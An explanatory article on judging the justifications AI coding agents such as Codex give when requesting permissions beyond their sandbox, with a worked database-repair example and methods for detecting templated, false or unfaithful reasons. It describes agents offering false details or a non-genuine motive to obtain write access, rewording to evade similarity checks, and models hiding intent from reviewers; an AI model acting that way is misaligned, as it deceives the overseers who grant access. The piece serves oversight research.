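# Telling templated from substantive justifications when AI agents request elevated permissions

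## What a permission request says and what its justification should show

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions through tools such as a command line, a browser or a database. The people who deploy an agent usually limit what it can do with those tools. A coding agent may be allowed to edit one project's files but not the rest of the disk, or to read a company's database but not change it. When a task requires an action outside these limits, the agent can look for another way to complete the task or ask for an exception.

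In a permission request, an AI agent asks to take one action that its current limits forbid. Elevated permission is access beyond the agent's default, and the justification is the agent's written explanation of why it should get that access. A reviewer, either a person or another model, approves or denies the request.

Language models produce fluent explanations easily, so a reviewer learns almost nothing from the fact that a request includes a justification. The reviewer needs to know whether the justification contains information specific to that request or would fit any other request equally well.

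### From a blocked action to a decision

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a useful example because much of its code and many of its instructions are public. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control. The sandbox, a restricted environment enforced by the operating system, determines what Codex can access. The approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. On a user's own machine, Codex has no network access by default and can write only inside the current project, where the version history folder is read-only. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe the same two layers for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

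Suppose Codex runs a command and the sandbox blocks it. Under an older policy, the Codex program itself asked the user whether to retry outside the sandbox. In August 2025, Dylan (2025), in *[approval_policy] Add OnRequest approval_policy*, added a policy meant to "tell the model about the sandbox, and let it decide" when to leave it. Under this policy, Codex returns the error to the model without interrupting the user. The model can then repeat the command with a justification and a flag that asks for escalated permissions. The flag makes Codex pause and show the user the command, the folder it would run in and the justification exactly as the model wrote it.

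The user can accept once, decline, or cancel. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* also lists two broader answers: accepting for the rest of the session, and accepting with a standing rule for similar commands. One justification can therefore cover actions the agent has not yet proposed.

Users can also hand the decision to Auto-review, a separate reviewer agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, if the reviewer denies a request, Codex passes its rationale to the main agent and tells that agent not to reach the same result by a workaround. The main agent may continue only if it finds a materially safer route. Otherwise it must stop and ask the user.

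A permission request has to include the command as well as the reason. A Codex bug fix titled *Chore* addressed a version of the interface in which the request included a reason but had no separate field for the command, and a user could see an empty approval prompt.

### What OpenAI has told Codex to write

Copies of the Codex repository on other servers preserve the wording of these instructions at several dates. Dylan's change added an optional text field called "justification", with two slightly different descriptions of what the model should write there. The field's description called for a "1-sentence explanation of why we want to run this command", while the tool's longer description called for one sentence on why the command needed escalated permissions.

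Explaining why a command should run is different from explaining why it needs extra permission. An agent that has just changed a project's code has a good reason to run the tests, but that doesn't justify running them outside the sandbox. Later prompts kept the more useful version. Both *gpt 5.1 codex max prompt* and *refactoring with_escalated_permissions to use SandboxPermissions instead* have the model explain in one short sentence why it needs the extra permission. But the August 2025 change added no check on what the model put in the field, and the project's own automated tests fill it with strings such as "because tests".

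By early February 2026 OpenAI had changed the instruction. The version edited on February 4 in *fix(core) Request Rule guidance tweak* (Hurd, 2026) tells the model to fill the same field with a short question asking whether the user wants to allow the action. OpenAI's example is "Do you want to download and install dependencies for this project?" On February 27, *Clarify escalation guidance for sandbox-related network failures* (daniel-oai, 2026) kept that wording and widened the circumstances in which Codex should ask. A test prompted this change. Codex had to install one package for a new program, but the sandbox blocked access to the package registry, and Codex could mistake the error for an ordinary network fault and give up without asking for permission.

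Wording of this kind affects many sessions. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that Codex builds its permission instructions from text files that ship with the program and places them before the user's first message. Every session under the same settings therefore starts from the same guidance.

The example question is clear, but it would fit any project that has dependencies. It states what Codex proposes to do, which the command already shows, without explaining why this project needs the download now. That may well be enough for installing a package, but it seems a poor pattern for riskier requests. An agent that followed it before altering a live database might write "Do you want to allow changes to the production database?" and would still have fully complied with the instruction.

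### One request, five justifications

Take that database as the case. An online shop runs a job every night that closes the day's shipped orders. One night the job stops at 02:14, and in the morning an engineer asks an agent to get it working again. The agent can read the production orders database, meaning the live one that the shop's website uses, but cannot change it. The crash has left 312 orders marked "in progress", and the job will not start while any order carries that mark. The agent asks for write access to the database. It might submit any of these:

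- (A) "I need elevated access to the production database to complete my task and resolve the issue."
- (B) "Last night's run stopped at 02:14 and left 312 orders marked 'in progress'. The job will not start until someone resets them, and my account can only read."
- (C) "Last night's run stopped at 02:14 and left 312 duplicate orders. The job will not start until I delete them, and my account can only read."
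- (D) "The job refuses to start because 312 orders still carry the 'in progress' mark from last night's crash. Clearing the mark takes write access, which I do not have."
- (E) "Standard recovery of the nightly orders job: one hour of write access to reset orders left 'in progress'."

Justification A is generic enough to fit nearly any database request. B is specific, true and relevant. C shares most of its words with B, but the 312 orders are real customer purchases, and an agent given write access on this basis would delete them.

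D contains the same true claims as B, but the agent asked for a different reason. It requested write access because a comment in an old repair script listed that as the first step. It looked for a supporting fact only when it had to fill in the field, and it would have asked even if the crash had left no stuck orders.

E is the text the agent submits every time this job crashes in this way. For E, assume that the shop's database team has already studied this kind of crash, written a recovery procedure and agreed to a one-hour grant whenever it happens.

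### Four questions about a justification

A program can check whether the wording is reused by comparing the text with earlier requests. It would find many matches for both the generic text (A) and the standard recovery text (E).

A justification depends on the case if different relevant facts would have required a different justification. If the crash had left no stuck orders, B would have had to change, but A could have stayed the same. Rewording A does not make it depend on the case. "Write privileges on the orders system would let me finish the repair I have been given" shares few words with A but is just as empty.

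A justification should be true and sufficient. C is not true. Whether a justification is sufficient depends on how much access the agent requests. B supports changing one mark on 312 orders, but not write access to every table in the database. Agents can request less access only if the system lets them. *Introduce Feature::RequestPermissions* (Hurd, 2026) moved Codex in that direction with an option to stay inside the sandbox and request one extra permission, such as writing to a specific folder.

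Researchers call a justification faithful if it gives the agent's real reason. D is not faithful, but C may be, because an agent that misread the database and thought the orders were duplicates would be reporting its real reason, even though that reason was wrong.

| Justification | Reused wording? | Depends on the case? | True and sufficient? | Real reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: generic | Yes | No | True, far from sufficient | Too vague to tell |
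| B: specific, true, relevant | No | Yes | Yes, for resetting the marks | Yes |
| C: specific but false | No | Yes, in its details | No | Possibly |
| D: true, but not the motive | No | Yes | Yes, for resetting the marks | No |
| E: standard, for a routine request | Yes | Only in naming the kind of crash | Yes, if the crash is of that kind | Yes |

A justification is templated if its content would fit many different requests equally well, however it is worded. A substantive justification states facts about the particular case that bear on whether the reviewer should grant the requested access.

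A justification can be neither templated nor substantive. The false account (C) is neither, since it fits no other request and its central claim is false. D counts as substantive even though it misreports the agent's motive, because the definition concerns what the text contains. A reviewer who knows that a justification is substantive still does not know whether it is faithful, and in this example rereading would not help, because B and D give the reader the same information.

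### Why reused wording is not itself a fault

The standard recovery text (E) is templated, and a reviewer can reasonably approve it. OpenAI relies on similar reasons in the standing rules that let its own engineers' agents run common commands outside the sandbox without asking. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) prints some of these rules. One covers viewing and listing proposed code changes on GitHub, with the justification "Allows read-only GitHub PR inspection via gh CLI." That sentence applies unchanged to every matching command. OpenAI's *Rules* explains that the justification is a reason for the rule. The rule's author supplies it.

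In such cases somebody has already thought through the whole class of actions. Writing a new justification for each request would give the reviewer more to read without adding useful information. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that fatigue is one reason users approve commands they do not fully understand, so the extra reading matters. Rejecting requests just because they repeat earlier wording would probably also push agents to vary their phrasing, which is easy for a language model and makes empty requests harder to spot.

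When a request uses standard wording, the reviewer still has to check that it belongs to the class somebody approved. If the nightly job had crashed because a disk was full, an agent could still submit E word for word, but the database team's earlier agreement would not apply. The reviewer can settle this by reading the job's log, but not by asking the agent for a more detailed justification, because the agent could be wrong about the disk too.

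### Why a good justification does not make an action safe

B is a true, relevant and sincere explanation of why the agent needs access, but granting the request could still end badly. The damage depends on what the agent does with the access. For example, a reset command with a mistake in its filter could change every order in the table.

A command can also do more than its justification covers. *Rules* gives the example of a single line that prepares files for saving to the version history and then deletes everything on the disk. A justification that mentioned only saving the files would be true but would leave out the deletion. Codex splits simple chains like this one into separate commands, checks each against the rules and applies the strictest result. When a script uses more advanced features, such as variables or redirection, Codex applies the rules to the whole script without splitting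 it.

OpenAI's policy for automated reviews limits what a justification can achieve. According to *Agent approvals & security*, the reviewer denies critical-risk actions outright and requires enough authorization from the user for high-risk ones. A good argument from the agent does not count as that authorization. In the nightly-job case, the reviewer would have to ask whether the engineer's instruction to get the job working again covers changing customers' orders, and B does not address that.

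In March 2026, *guardian initial feedback / tweaks* (Cunningham, 2026) changed what Codex sends to its automated reviewer. Codex now includes the agent's justification only in the data on the proposed action, and no longer repeats it as background on why the agent is retrying. That background still includes genuine error messages from the sandbox. The change separates the agent's account of a failure from the system's record of it, which seems right, since a reviewer who mistook C for a log entry would find it quite convincing.

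Trębacz and colleagues argue that training the main agent to finish the user's task creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. They also caution that a model deliberately hiding its intent may still produce a request that looks benign, or may do harm inside the sandbox, where it never has to justify its actions. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for those risks, alongside the review of requests.

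## Measuring repeated wording

An organisation that logs its agents' justifications can search them for reused text with standard programs that compare words, grammar or approximate meaning. The log should include the command and task for each justification, because reuse within one recurring job may be harmless.

### Comparing two texts

To compare two justifications, a program puts both in lower case, removes the punctuation and lists every run of three consecutive words, keeping each distinct run once. Jaccard similarity is the number of runs that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in either:

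J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| ÷ |X ∪ Y|

Here X and Y are the two sets of runs. A score of 1 means the sets are identical, and 0 means they share no runs.

The justifications "I need write access to complete my task" and "I need write access to finish my task" each have eight words and therefore six three-word runs.

| Only in the first | In both | Only in the second |
|---|---|---|
| access to complete | I need write | access to finish |
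| to complete my | need write access | to finish my |
| complete my task | write access to | finish my task |

Three of the nine runs appear in both texts, so the similarity is 3 ÷ 9, or 0.33. The texts differ by only one word, but that word belongs to three runs in each. Comparing single words would give 7 ÷ 9, or 0.78, but ignore word order. Longer runs produce fewer accidental matches, but an agent can avoid a match with less rewording.

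The same calculation gives some awkward results for the database justifications. The last row compares B with an honest report of a second crash, which matches B except that the run stopped at 03:40 and left 87 orders.

| Pair | Runs in both | Runs in either | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and the rewording of A ("Write privileges on the orders system…") | 0 | 28 | 0 |
| B (true) and D (same facts, different motive) | 0 | 53 | 0 |
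| B (true) and C (false) | 16 | 34 | 0.47 |
| B and an honest report of a second crash | 20 | 32 | 0.63 |

B and D share no runs, while B overlaps heavily with the false account in C. The pair with the highest score consists of two honest reports about different nights.

### Searching a large log

A log of 100,000 justifications contains about five billion pairs, too many to compare one by one at reasonable cost. MinHash is a standard way to estimate Jaccard similarity from a short summary of each text:

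1. Choose a set of hash functions, say 128. Each one turns any run of words into a number that is effectively random but always the same for that run.
2. For each justification, apply the first function to every run and keep only the smallest result. Repeat with the other functions. The 128 numbers that remain are the text's signature.
3. Compare two signatures position by position. The share of positions that match is an estimate of the Jaccard similarity.

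This works because each run found in either text is equally likely to receive the smallest number. The two minimums match when the run with the smallest number appears in both texts, which happens with probability J. The standard error of the estimate is √(J(1 − J) ÷ k), where k is the number of functions. With 128 functions, the estimate for B and C would typically fall within about 0.04 of the true 0.47.

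To avoid comparing every pair of signatures, the program can cut each signature into 32 bands of four numbers and compare only texts that agree on at least one whole band. A pair with similarity J passes this filter with probability 1 − (1 − J⁴)³², which is nearly 100% at J = 0.8, about 80% at 0.47 and about 5% at 0.2. The rewording of A would essentially never match A.

### Scoring the whole log by compression

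A file compressor such as gzip replaces repeated strings with short pointers to an earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. The compression ratio uses this to score a whole collection:

CR = size of all the texts joined together ÷ size after compression

A higher ratio means more repetition. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compared this ratio with slower scores on news summaries from six language models, and found that it captured much the same information as most of them. It recommends reporting two other scores alongside the ratio. Self-BLEU averages the word overlap between pairs of texts. Self-repetition counts how many other texts contain each four-word run in a text, then takes the logarithm of the total plus one. Self-repetition is first calculated for each text, so it could also pick out individual justifications in a permission log.

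Length distorts these comparisons. In the same study, news articles averaging 452 words had a compression ratio of 2.62, while summaries averaging 52 words had a ratio of 2.28. People wrote both, but the longer texts looked more repetitive. To find out whether justifications became more uniform after a change of instructions, such as OpenAI's switch to a short question in February 2026, an organisation should compare samples with the same number of texts and similar lengths. It should also sort each sample by task before compressing it, because gzip searches only the previous 32 kilobytes for earlier copies, which is roughly two hundred justifications the length of B.

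### Repeated sentence patterns

An agent that swaps words may still keep the same sentence structure. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to detect this. A program labels every word with its part of speech, such as noun or adjective, then looks for syntactic templates, which are label sequences that recur across the collection at least a chosen number of times. Shaib and colleagues looked at sequences of four to eight labels and kept the hundred most frequent.

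"I need elevated access to the production database" and "I want full control over the billing server" have the same grammatical pattern (pronoun, verb, adjective, noun, preposition, article, noun, noun). They share only the words "I" and "the", so a search for shared three-word phrases would miss the resemblance.

Shaib and colleagues tested eight instruction-tuned models of that period, along with GPT-4o, on summarising tasks. On film reviews, an average of 95% of model outputs contained at least one six-label template, compared with 38% of human-written texts. Changing the sampling settings that control randomness barely affected the rate for OLMo, a model with public training data. Much of the repetition seems to come from that training data. The researchers found 75% of OLMo's templates among common sequences in a large sample of the data, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences.

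The gap was much smaller for systematic reviews of medical evidence, where 83.3% of the human-written texts contained a template, against an average of 88.3% for the models. Shaib and colleagues attribute this to the genre, which is formulaic no matter who writes it. Permission requests are probably closer to medical reviews than to film reviews. A shared pattern also doesn't show whether a request has substance. "I see severe corruption in the billing table" has the same structure as the two empty requests above, but it reports a fact that someone could check.

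### Similar meanings in different words

To catch rewording, a program has to compare meaning. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and texts with related meanings usually get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors u and v align:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds the results, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of their lengths. A clustering program then groups nearby texts. K-means, one of the baselines in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (2024), needs the number of groups in advance. HDBSCAN instead finds dense regions and leaves isolated texts ungrouped, which suits a log with an unknown number of stock reasons. An investigator can read a few justifications from each group and count the different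 commands they accompanied.

It is hard to decide what counts as a high similarity score. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Average similarities between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, although Jiang and colleagues describe that range as a guide to the scale, not as a matched baseline.

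Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a stricter comparison from the same research group's data. They took pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Ordinary pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the original effect remained, but much of the measured similarity came from answering the same question.

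Every justification in a permission log explains why the agent should get access, so even two good and unrelated reasons may score quite high for similarity. An organisation would do better to set its threshold from its own log, by having people pick out pairs of justifications that give different reasons and checking how those pairs score.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared embedding scores with human ratings of 90 pairs of answers. Whole-text embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with people's ratings of how similar the meanings were. Matching the texts sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation to 0.61. For justifications of two or three sentences, this matching would require little extra computation.

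Qiu and colleagues also measured 18 models with 25 scores. On their scale, 1 means that two models' answers are as close as two answers from a single model, and 0 means they are as far apart as random pairs. Embedding similarity was 0.91 and one common measure of word overlap was 0.34, so the answers were similar in meaning but differed in wording. An organisation that switches models could therefore see its word-overlap scores fall while its agents' reasons stay just as generic. Models also became more repetitive within their own output between 2024 and 2026 on most of the scores that changed significantly.

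These experiments used open-ended requests, many of them creative, and Qiu and colleagues tested mostly smaller models. The experiments also don't establish how varied people's answers would be on the same tasks. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) summarises a separate result from Wenger and Kenett, who found that model answers on standard creativity tests resembled one another substantially more than human answers did. How far this carries over to permission requests is uncertain, because a person explaining the same crash would have few true things to say.

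### Boilerplate in company reports

Accounting researchers have studied a similar problem for years. Companies must describe their business and its risks to investors, and regulators complain that many companies use wording that would suit any firm.

Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015), in *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting*, studied 87,608 annual reports from companies in 42 countries outside the United States. They listed four-word phrases that were extremely common among reports from the same country, leaving out phrases that regulation probably required. Their boilerplate score is the percentage of a report's words that fall in sentences containing at least one listed phrase.

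Lang and Stice-Lawrence tested the score by checking whether it varied as expected with other measures. When countries required firms to adopt international accounting standards meant to produce fuller disclosure, boilerplate fell relative to a comparison group. Companies with higher combined scores for boilerplate and hard-to-read prose tended to have shares that were harder to trade, fewer analysts following them and less ownership by investment funds. Lang and Stice-Lawrence were hesitant to call these relationships causal, and Chen and Li (2015) examined other explanations in *Discussion of "Textual analysis and international financial reporting"*.

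Excluding required phrases would also work well for a permission log. An organisation could remove approved texts such as E, and any wording its own instructions prescribe, before looking for common phrases. Scoring whole sentences would work less well because justifications are so short. Many agents with read-only accounts might write "my account can only read". If that phrase were on the list of common phrases, the whole second sentence of B would count as boilerplate. That sentence contains 15 of B's 28 words, including the important fact that the job will not start.

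### Counting names and figures

Less boilerplate does not guarantee more detail, so some researchers measure detail directly. In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) used software to count names of people, places and organisations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates, then divided the total by the number of words. On this measure, a company that names Microsoft as its supplier scores higher than one that mentions "a supplier". The average risk section had about five such items per hundred words.

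To check the measure, the researchers asked accounting students to rate the specificity of a sample of risk sections. The students' ratings correlated with the software's scores at 0.51, so the scores matched human judgment only roughly. Average ratings still rose steadily from the lowest-scoring fifth of the sections to the highest.

Hope and colleagues then looked at 14,865 annual filings. Share prices moved more, in either direction, after filings with more specific risk sections. The effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity was associated with an extra movement of 0.08 percentage points, compared with an average movement of 4%. The firms' 2006 scores were unrelated to price movements after their filings from 2001 to 2004, before the risk section was compulsory, which makes it less likely that the score only reflected a lasting trait of the firms. In a smaller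 set of analysts' reports, the gap between the best-case and worst-case valuations predicted the size of the forecast error only for companies with specific disclosures.

When the researchers split the score, figures and dates were clearly related to price movements, but names were not. What the details describe may matter too. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures* reports experiments in which more names and numbers made people more willing to invest when the text explained the causes of a risk. People responded differently when the text focused on consequences.

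Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, found that between 1996 and 2013 American annual reports became longer and less specific and contained more boilerplate.

The specificity score rests on an assumption that is a serious obstacle to using it on agents. Hope and colleagues assume that a company can give or withhold details but cannot give false ones. That is a reasonable simplification for companies that investors can sue, but an agent can give false details, which is the whole problem with C.

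### Which of the five justifications the measures separate

A specificity score for permission requests would need different categories. The original list doesn't cover the 312 orders, which are neither money nor a percentage. The table below counts times, dates, quantities and the names of particular machines. It includes a sixth text, which rewords A and adds details: "At 09:40 on Tuesday, write privileges on db-3 would let me finish the repair I have been given."

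| Justification | Reused wording in the log? | Specific items per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| A: generic | Yes, for many kinds of command | 0 |
| A, reworded with details added | No | 16.7 |
| B: specific, true, relevant | Only if similar crashes recur | 10.7 |
| C: specific but false | Only if similar crashes recur | 11.5 |
| D: true, but not the motive | Only if similar crashes recur | 6.9 |
| E: standard, for a routine request | Yes, for one kind of command | 5.6 |

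Word overlap separates A and E from the other three original justifications. If the log also records commands, an investigator can tell A from E, because A appears with many different requests while E always appears with the same one. Being able to tell them apart seems to be the most useful result of these methods, and it depends on the command as much as on the text.

This separation can easily fail. If the nightly job crashed every week, honest reports would resemble one another as closely as B and the second-crash report do, and a strict threshold would flag them all. The same problem arises when police officers describe similar stops in similar words. Replacing times and quantities with placeholders before the comparison helps an investigator find stock phrasing, but it would make B and the second-crash report identical, even though both are honest.

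The reworded version of A shares no three-word run with the original and has the highest specificity score in the table, but its details (a time, a day and a machine) don't explain why the agent needs to write to the database. Embeddings might still place it near A, but an agent can keep rewording until they no longer do, and an instruction to vary the text may be enough to achieve this. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors and tried prompts meant to increase variety. The strongest prompt raised one measure of spread among the embeddings from 44 to 120, while the estimated number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be chance. The idea count is also uncertain because more of the answers became hard to classify. Information-based scores, which test whether a text helps to identify the facts of its own case, would be harder to raise with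 irrelevant detail.

None of the measures usefully separates B, C and D. B has more word overlap with C than with D, and C has the highest specificity score of the original five. Looking up the 312 orders would expose the error in C, but D would pass the same check.

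## Testing whether a justification depends on its case

To find out whether a justification depends on its case, a tester has to compare it with the facts behind the request. Measures of repeated wording don't do this because they only compare justifications with each other. The tester can swap the justification onto a different request, change the case and run the agent again, or ask a human or model judge to match the justification to its case.

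Suppose the online shop's log holds eight requests for write access to the orders database. Two came after the nightly job crashed on different nights, each time leaving orders marked "in progress". The other six came from unrelated tasks: correcting a tax rate, removing a former customer's details, reversing a double payment, adding a column for gift messages, cancelling expired discounts and repairing badly imported addresses.

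### The matching test

1. Take one justification and the records of all eight cases. Each record contains the task and what the agent had seen when it made the request, but no justification.
2. Show the judge the justification and the eight records in random order, and ask which case it came from.
3. Repeat with other justifications and compare the share of correct answers with chance, which is one in eight.

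With the generic text (A), the judge can only guess. The standard recovery text (E) narrows the choice to the two crashes, so the judge would be right about half the time. B gives the time of the failure and the number of stuck orders, so the judge should nearly always find the right night.

The result depends heavily on the candidates. Even "I need to fix the nightly job" would score well against six unrelated tasks, so the tester should choose requests for the same access through similar commands. This is hard if the log contains only a few such requests. Irrelevant details can also identify the case. The padded version of A ("At 09:40 on Tuesday, write privileges on db-3…") would be easy to match if the records showed the time and machine of each request, so the tester should remove those details first.

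The judge also has to understand the work. A judge who doesn't know that an "in progress" mark stops the job might fail to match D, and D would get a low score because of the judge's lack of knowledge rather than a flaw in the justification.

### The swap test

Here the judge sees one justification and one request, and decides whether they belong together. Half the pairs are real. In the other half, the tester has attached the justification to a different request. The score is:

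share of real pairs accepted + share of swapped pairs rejected − 1

A judge who accepts 90% of the real pairs and rejects 80% of the swapped ones gives a score of 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. The judge would accept every pair for the generic text (A), so its score would be 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

Robertson and Koyejo (2025) ran a closely related test in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*. They prompted GPT-4o-mini to play about 30 roles in each of ten writing tasks, such as translating or summarising. Some roles did the task faithfully, while others distorted the source or gave a generic, low-effort answer. The same model then judged whether two responses came from the same source.

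The researchers measured how often a pair of faithful responses outscored a pair containing one bad response. Guessing would score 0.5, and the result was between 0.70 and 0.77 in nine tasks. When they showed the same model a reference and asked which response was better, it averaged 0.66, compared with 0.73 for the same-source question.

That advantage may not carry over to a strong reviewer. On both tasks in a smaller rerun, Llama 3.3 as the judge separated good roles from bad ones better when asked about quality with a reference than when asked the same-source question. Permission reviewers can usually consult the case record, so their situation is closer to that of the judge with a reference.

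The tenth task was writing peer reviews of research papers, where the same-source question scored only 0.54. Robertson and Koyejo attribute this to how much a review compresses its paper. But the summaries in one of their news datasets were almost as compressed and scored 0.77, so compression can't be the whole explanation. The reviews also followed a fixed template, as permission requests often do, so their low score is worrying for anyone planning a swap test.

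### The counterfactual test

The matching and swap tests work on texts already in the log. In the counterfactual test, the tester runs the agent again:

1. Copy the database, the job's log and the engineer's instruction as they stood before the request.
2. Run the agent on the copy several times. Record how often it asks for write access and what it writes.
3. Change one relevant fact in the copy and run the agent the same number of times.
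4. Do the same with an irrelevant fact, as a control.

For the nightly job, the changes might look like this:

| Change to the case | What a case-dependent justification should do |
|---|---|
| 87 stuck orders instead of 312 | Report 87, if it gives a number at all |
| No stuck orders; the job stopped because a disk was full | Disappear with the request, or give a different reason |
| A different engineer gives the instruction | Stay much the same |

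An agent that relies on A would write the same justification every time. The agent behind D would probably find a new supporting fact and ask again, so its text would pass. The tester can also learn something about the agent's real reasons by recording whether it stops making the request.

Agents vary from run to run, so comparing one run before the change with one after it proves little. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated experiments of this kind on ordinary prompts, with 30 responses for each version. In one example, the model Gemma wrongly described the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating agent renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30. The researchers counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage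 points, and as leaving it unchanged if the rate moved by 15 or less. The wide gap between these thresholds is sensible because, with 30 responses on each side, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 10 points or more.

A full investigation of 5 to 15 experiments cost $1 to $2. Rerunning an agent through a long task would cost more, so the test suits periodic audits better than live review.

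The edited case also has to make sense. If the tester clears the stuck orders but leaves an error message about them in the job's log, the agent sees contradictory evidence, and the tester has no right answer to compare with its justification. Karvonen and colleagues filter out edits that change several things at once.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that changing only one thing can miss how a model responds to combinations of facts. They avoid artificial edits by picking pairs of real records that differ in at most two features. A large permission log could supply similar pairs, such as two real crashes with different causes.

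### Measuring the information in bits

The matching test has a mathematical counterpart. Let c be a case and j a justification. The pointwise score compares how likely the agent is to write j in case c with how likely it is to write j overall:

score(j, c) = log₂ [p(j | c) ÷ p(j)]

The average of this score over all the agent's cases and justifications is the mutual information between them:

I(J; C) = Σ p(j, c) × log₂ [p(j | c) ÷ p(j)]

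With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each bit halves the number of equally likely cases. Take the eight requests as equally likely, consider each text separately, and suppose the agent writes it in every case it fits and in no other:

| Justification | Cases it fits | p(j) | Ratio | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: generic | 8 | 1 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | 0 bits |
| E: standard, for a routine request | 2 | 1/4 | 1 ÷ 1/4 = 4 | 2 bits |
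| B: specific, true, relevant | 1 | 1/8 | 1 ÷ 1/8 = 8 | 3 bits |

An agent could not raise its score by rewording A. If it chose at random among a hundred paraphrases of A in every case, each paraphrase would be rare but no more likely in one case than another, so the score would stay at 0. C would score as many bits as B, because a false account can still identify the right night.

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, used the same formula to stop early chatbots from answering everything with "I don't know". They scored each reply by its log probability given the user's message minus its log probability without the message. On Twitter conversations, this raised the ratio of distinct word pairs to total words generated from 0.107 to 0.175. The subtraction also penalised fluent sentences, because they are common too,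 and let through some ungrammatical replies until the researchers limited the penalty to the first few words. A permission checker that used this score could also favour odd phrasing.

Real justifications rarely repeat word for word, so a checker can't estimate these probabilities by counting. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model instead. The model assigns a probability to each successive word or word fragment, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. The checker would calculate the justification's probability with and without the case record in the prompt, then take the difference of the logarithms.

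Xu and colleagues developed the method for peer reviews, scoring each review by how much it helped predict another review of the same paper. A model first rewrote both reviews in a standard style so that shared mannerisms would not affect the score. Padding every review with the same meaningless sentences raised the grades GPT-4o gave them but did not significantly raise the information score.

### When a justification only repeats the request

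One of the eight requests might come with this justification: "I need to add a column for gift messages to the orders table, and that takes write access." It fits only that request, so it carries 3 bits of information about which of the eight it belongs to, and a judge would match it correctly every time. But like OpenAI's example question about installing dependencies, it restates the command without giving a reason for it.

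The remedy is to count only information that the request doesn't already contain. If r is the request, including its command, time and machine, the score becomes:

score(j, c given r) = log₂ [p(j | c, r) ÷ p(j | r)]

A text that repeats the request is about as easy to predict from r alone as from r and the case, so it scores close to 0. The padded version of A also loses its advantage, since the time and machine are part of r. Xu and colleagues do something similar by giving the model a paper's abstract before it scores a review, so that summarising the abstract raises reviewers' scores little. In a matching test, the tester can get the same effect by using only candidates with the same command.

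Earlier research on explanations from question-answering models encountered the same problem. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answer. Explanations often "leak" the answer, which lets the observer predict it without learning anything about the reason. They estimated that human-written explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another.

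Their observer was itself a language model, which tried to predict each answer from the question and explanation together, from the question alone, and from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone was enough, they classed it as leaking. They then calculated the benefit of adding the explanation separately for each class:

benefit = accuracy with question and explanation − accuracy with question alone

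The leakage-adjusted score is the plain average of the two benefits, so the leaking explanations can't dominate just because there are more of them.

On commonsense questions, human explanations scored 14.7 percentage points and the best model's scored 10.3. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the observer predicted one model's answers with 94% accuracy when it had the explanations, yet the explanations' adjusted score was −15.8. Paid raters did not reliably prefer explanations with high adjusted scores. Their ratings tracked leakage more closely, so people who rate permission requests may also give credit for a clear restatement.

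Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, found that leakage adjustment still gave high scores to what they call vacuous rationales. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is the refrigerator, a vacuous rationale says that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. Their method, also called REV, uses this sentence as a baseline, b. One model predicts the answer y from b alone, and another predicts it from b together with the real rationale, r:

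REV = log p(y | r, b) − log p(y | b)

A rationale that adds nothing to the baseline scores about 0, and one that points away from the answer scores below 0. On 230 commonsense questions, REV ranked four sources of rationales in the same order as human raters, while the leakage-adjusted score swapped two of them.

REV also detected templates. Human-written rationales had an average REV score of 0.79 on a commonsense dataset but only 0.08 on a dataset where most of them followed a pattern such as "A implies B". To adapt REV to permission requests, an organisation could use a bare restatement of the command as the baseline and the correct decision as the answer. It would need a good collection of past justifications and decisions to train the two models.

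Chen and colleagues acknowledge that REV does not measure whether a rationale is true. GPT-3 and LaMDA received similar average REV scores, although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59%.

### Predicting what the agent would do in other cases

A good justification should also let the reader work out when the agent would not have asked. A reader can infer from B that the agent would have no reason to request write access on a night without stuck orders, but A gives no basis for such a prediction.

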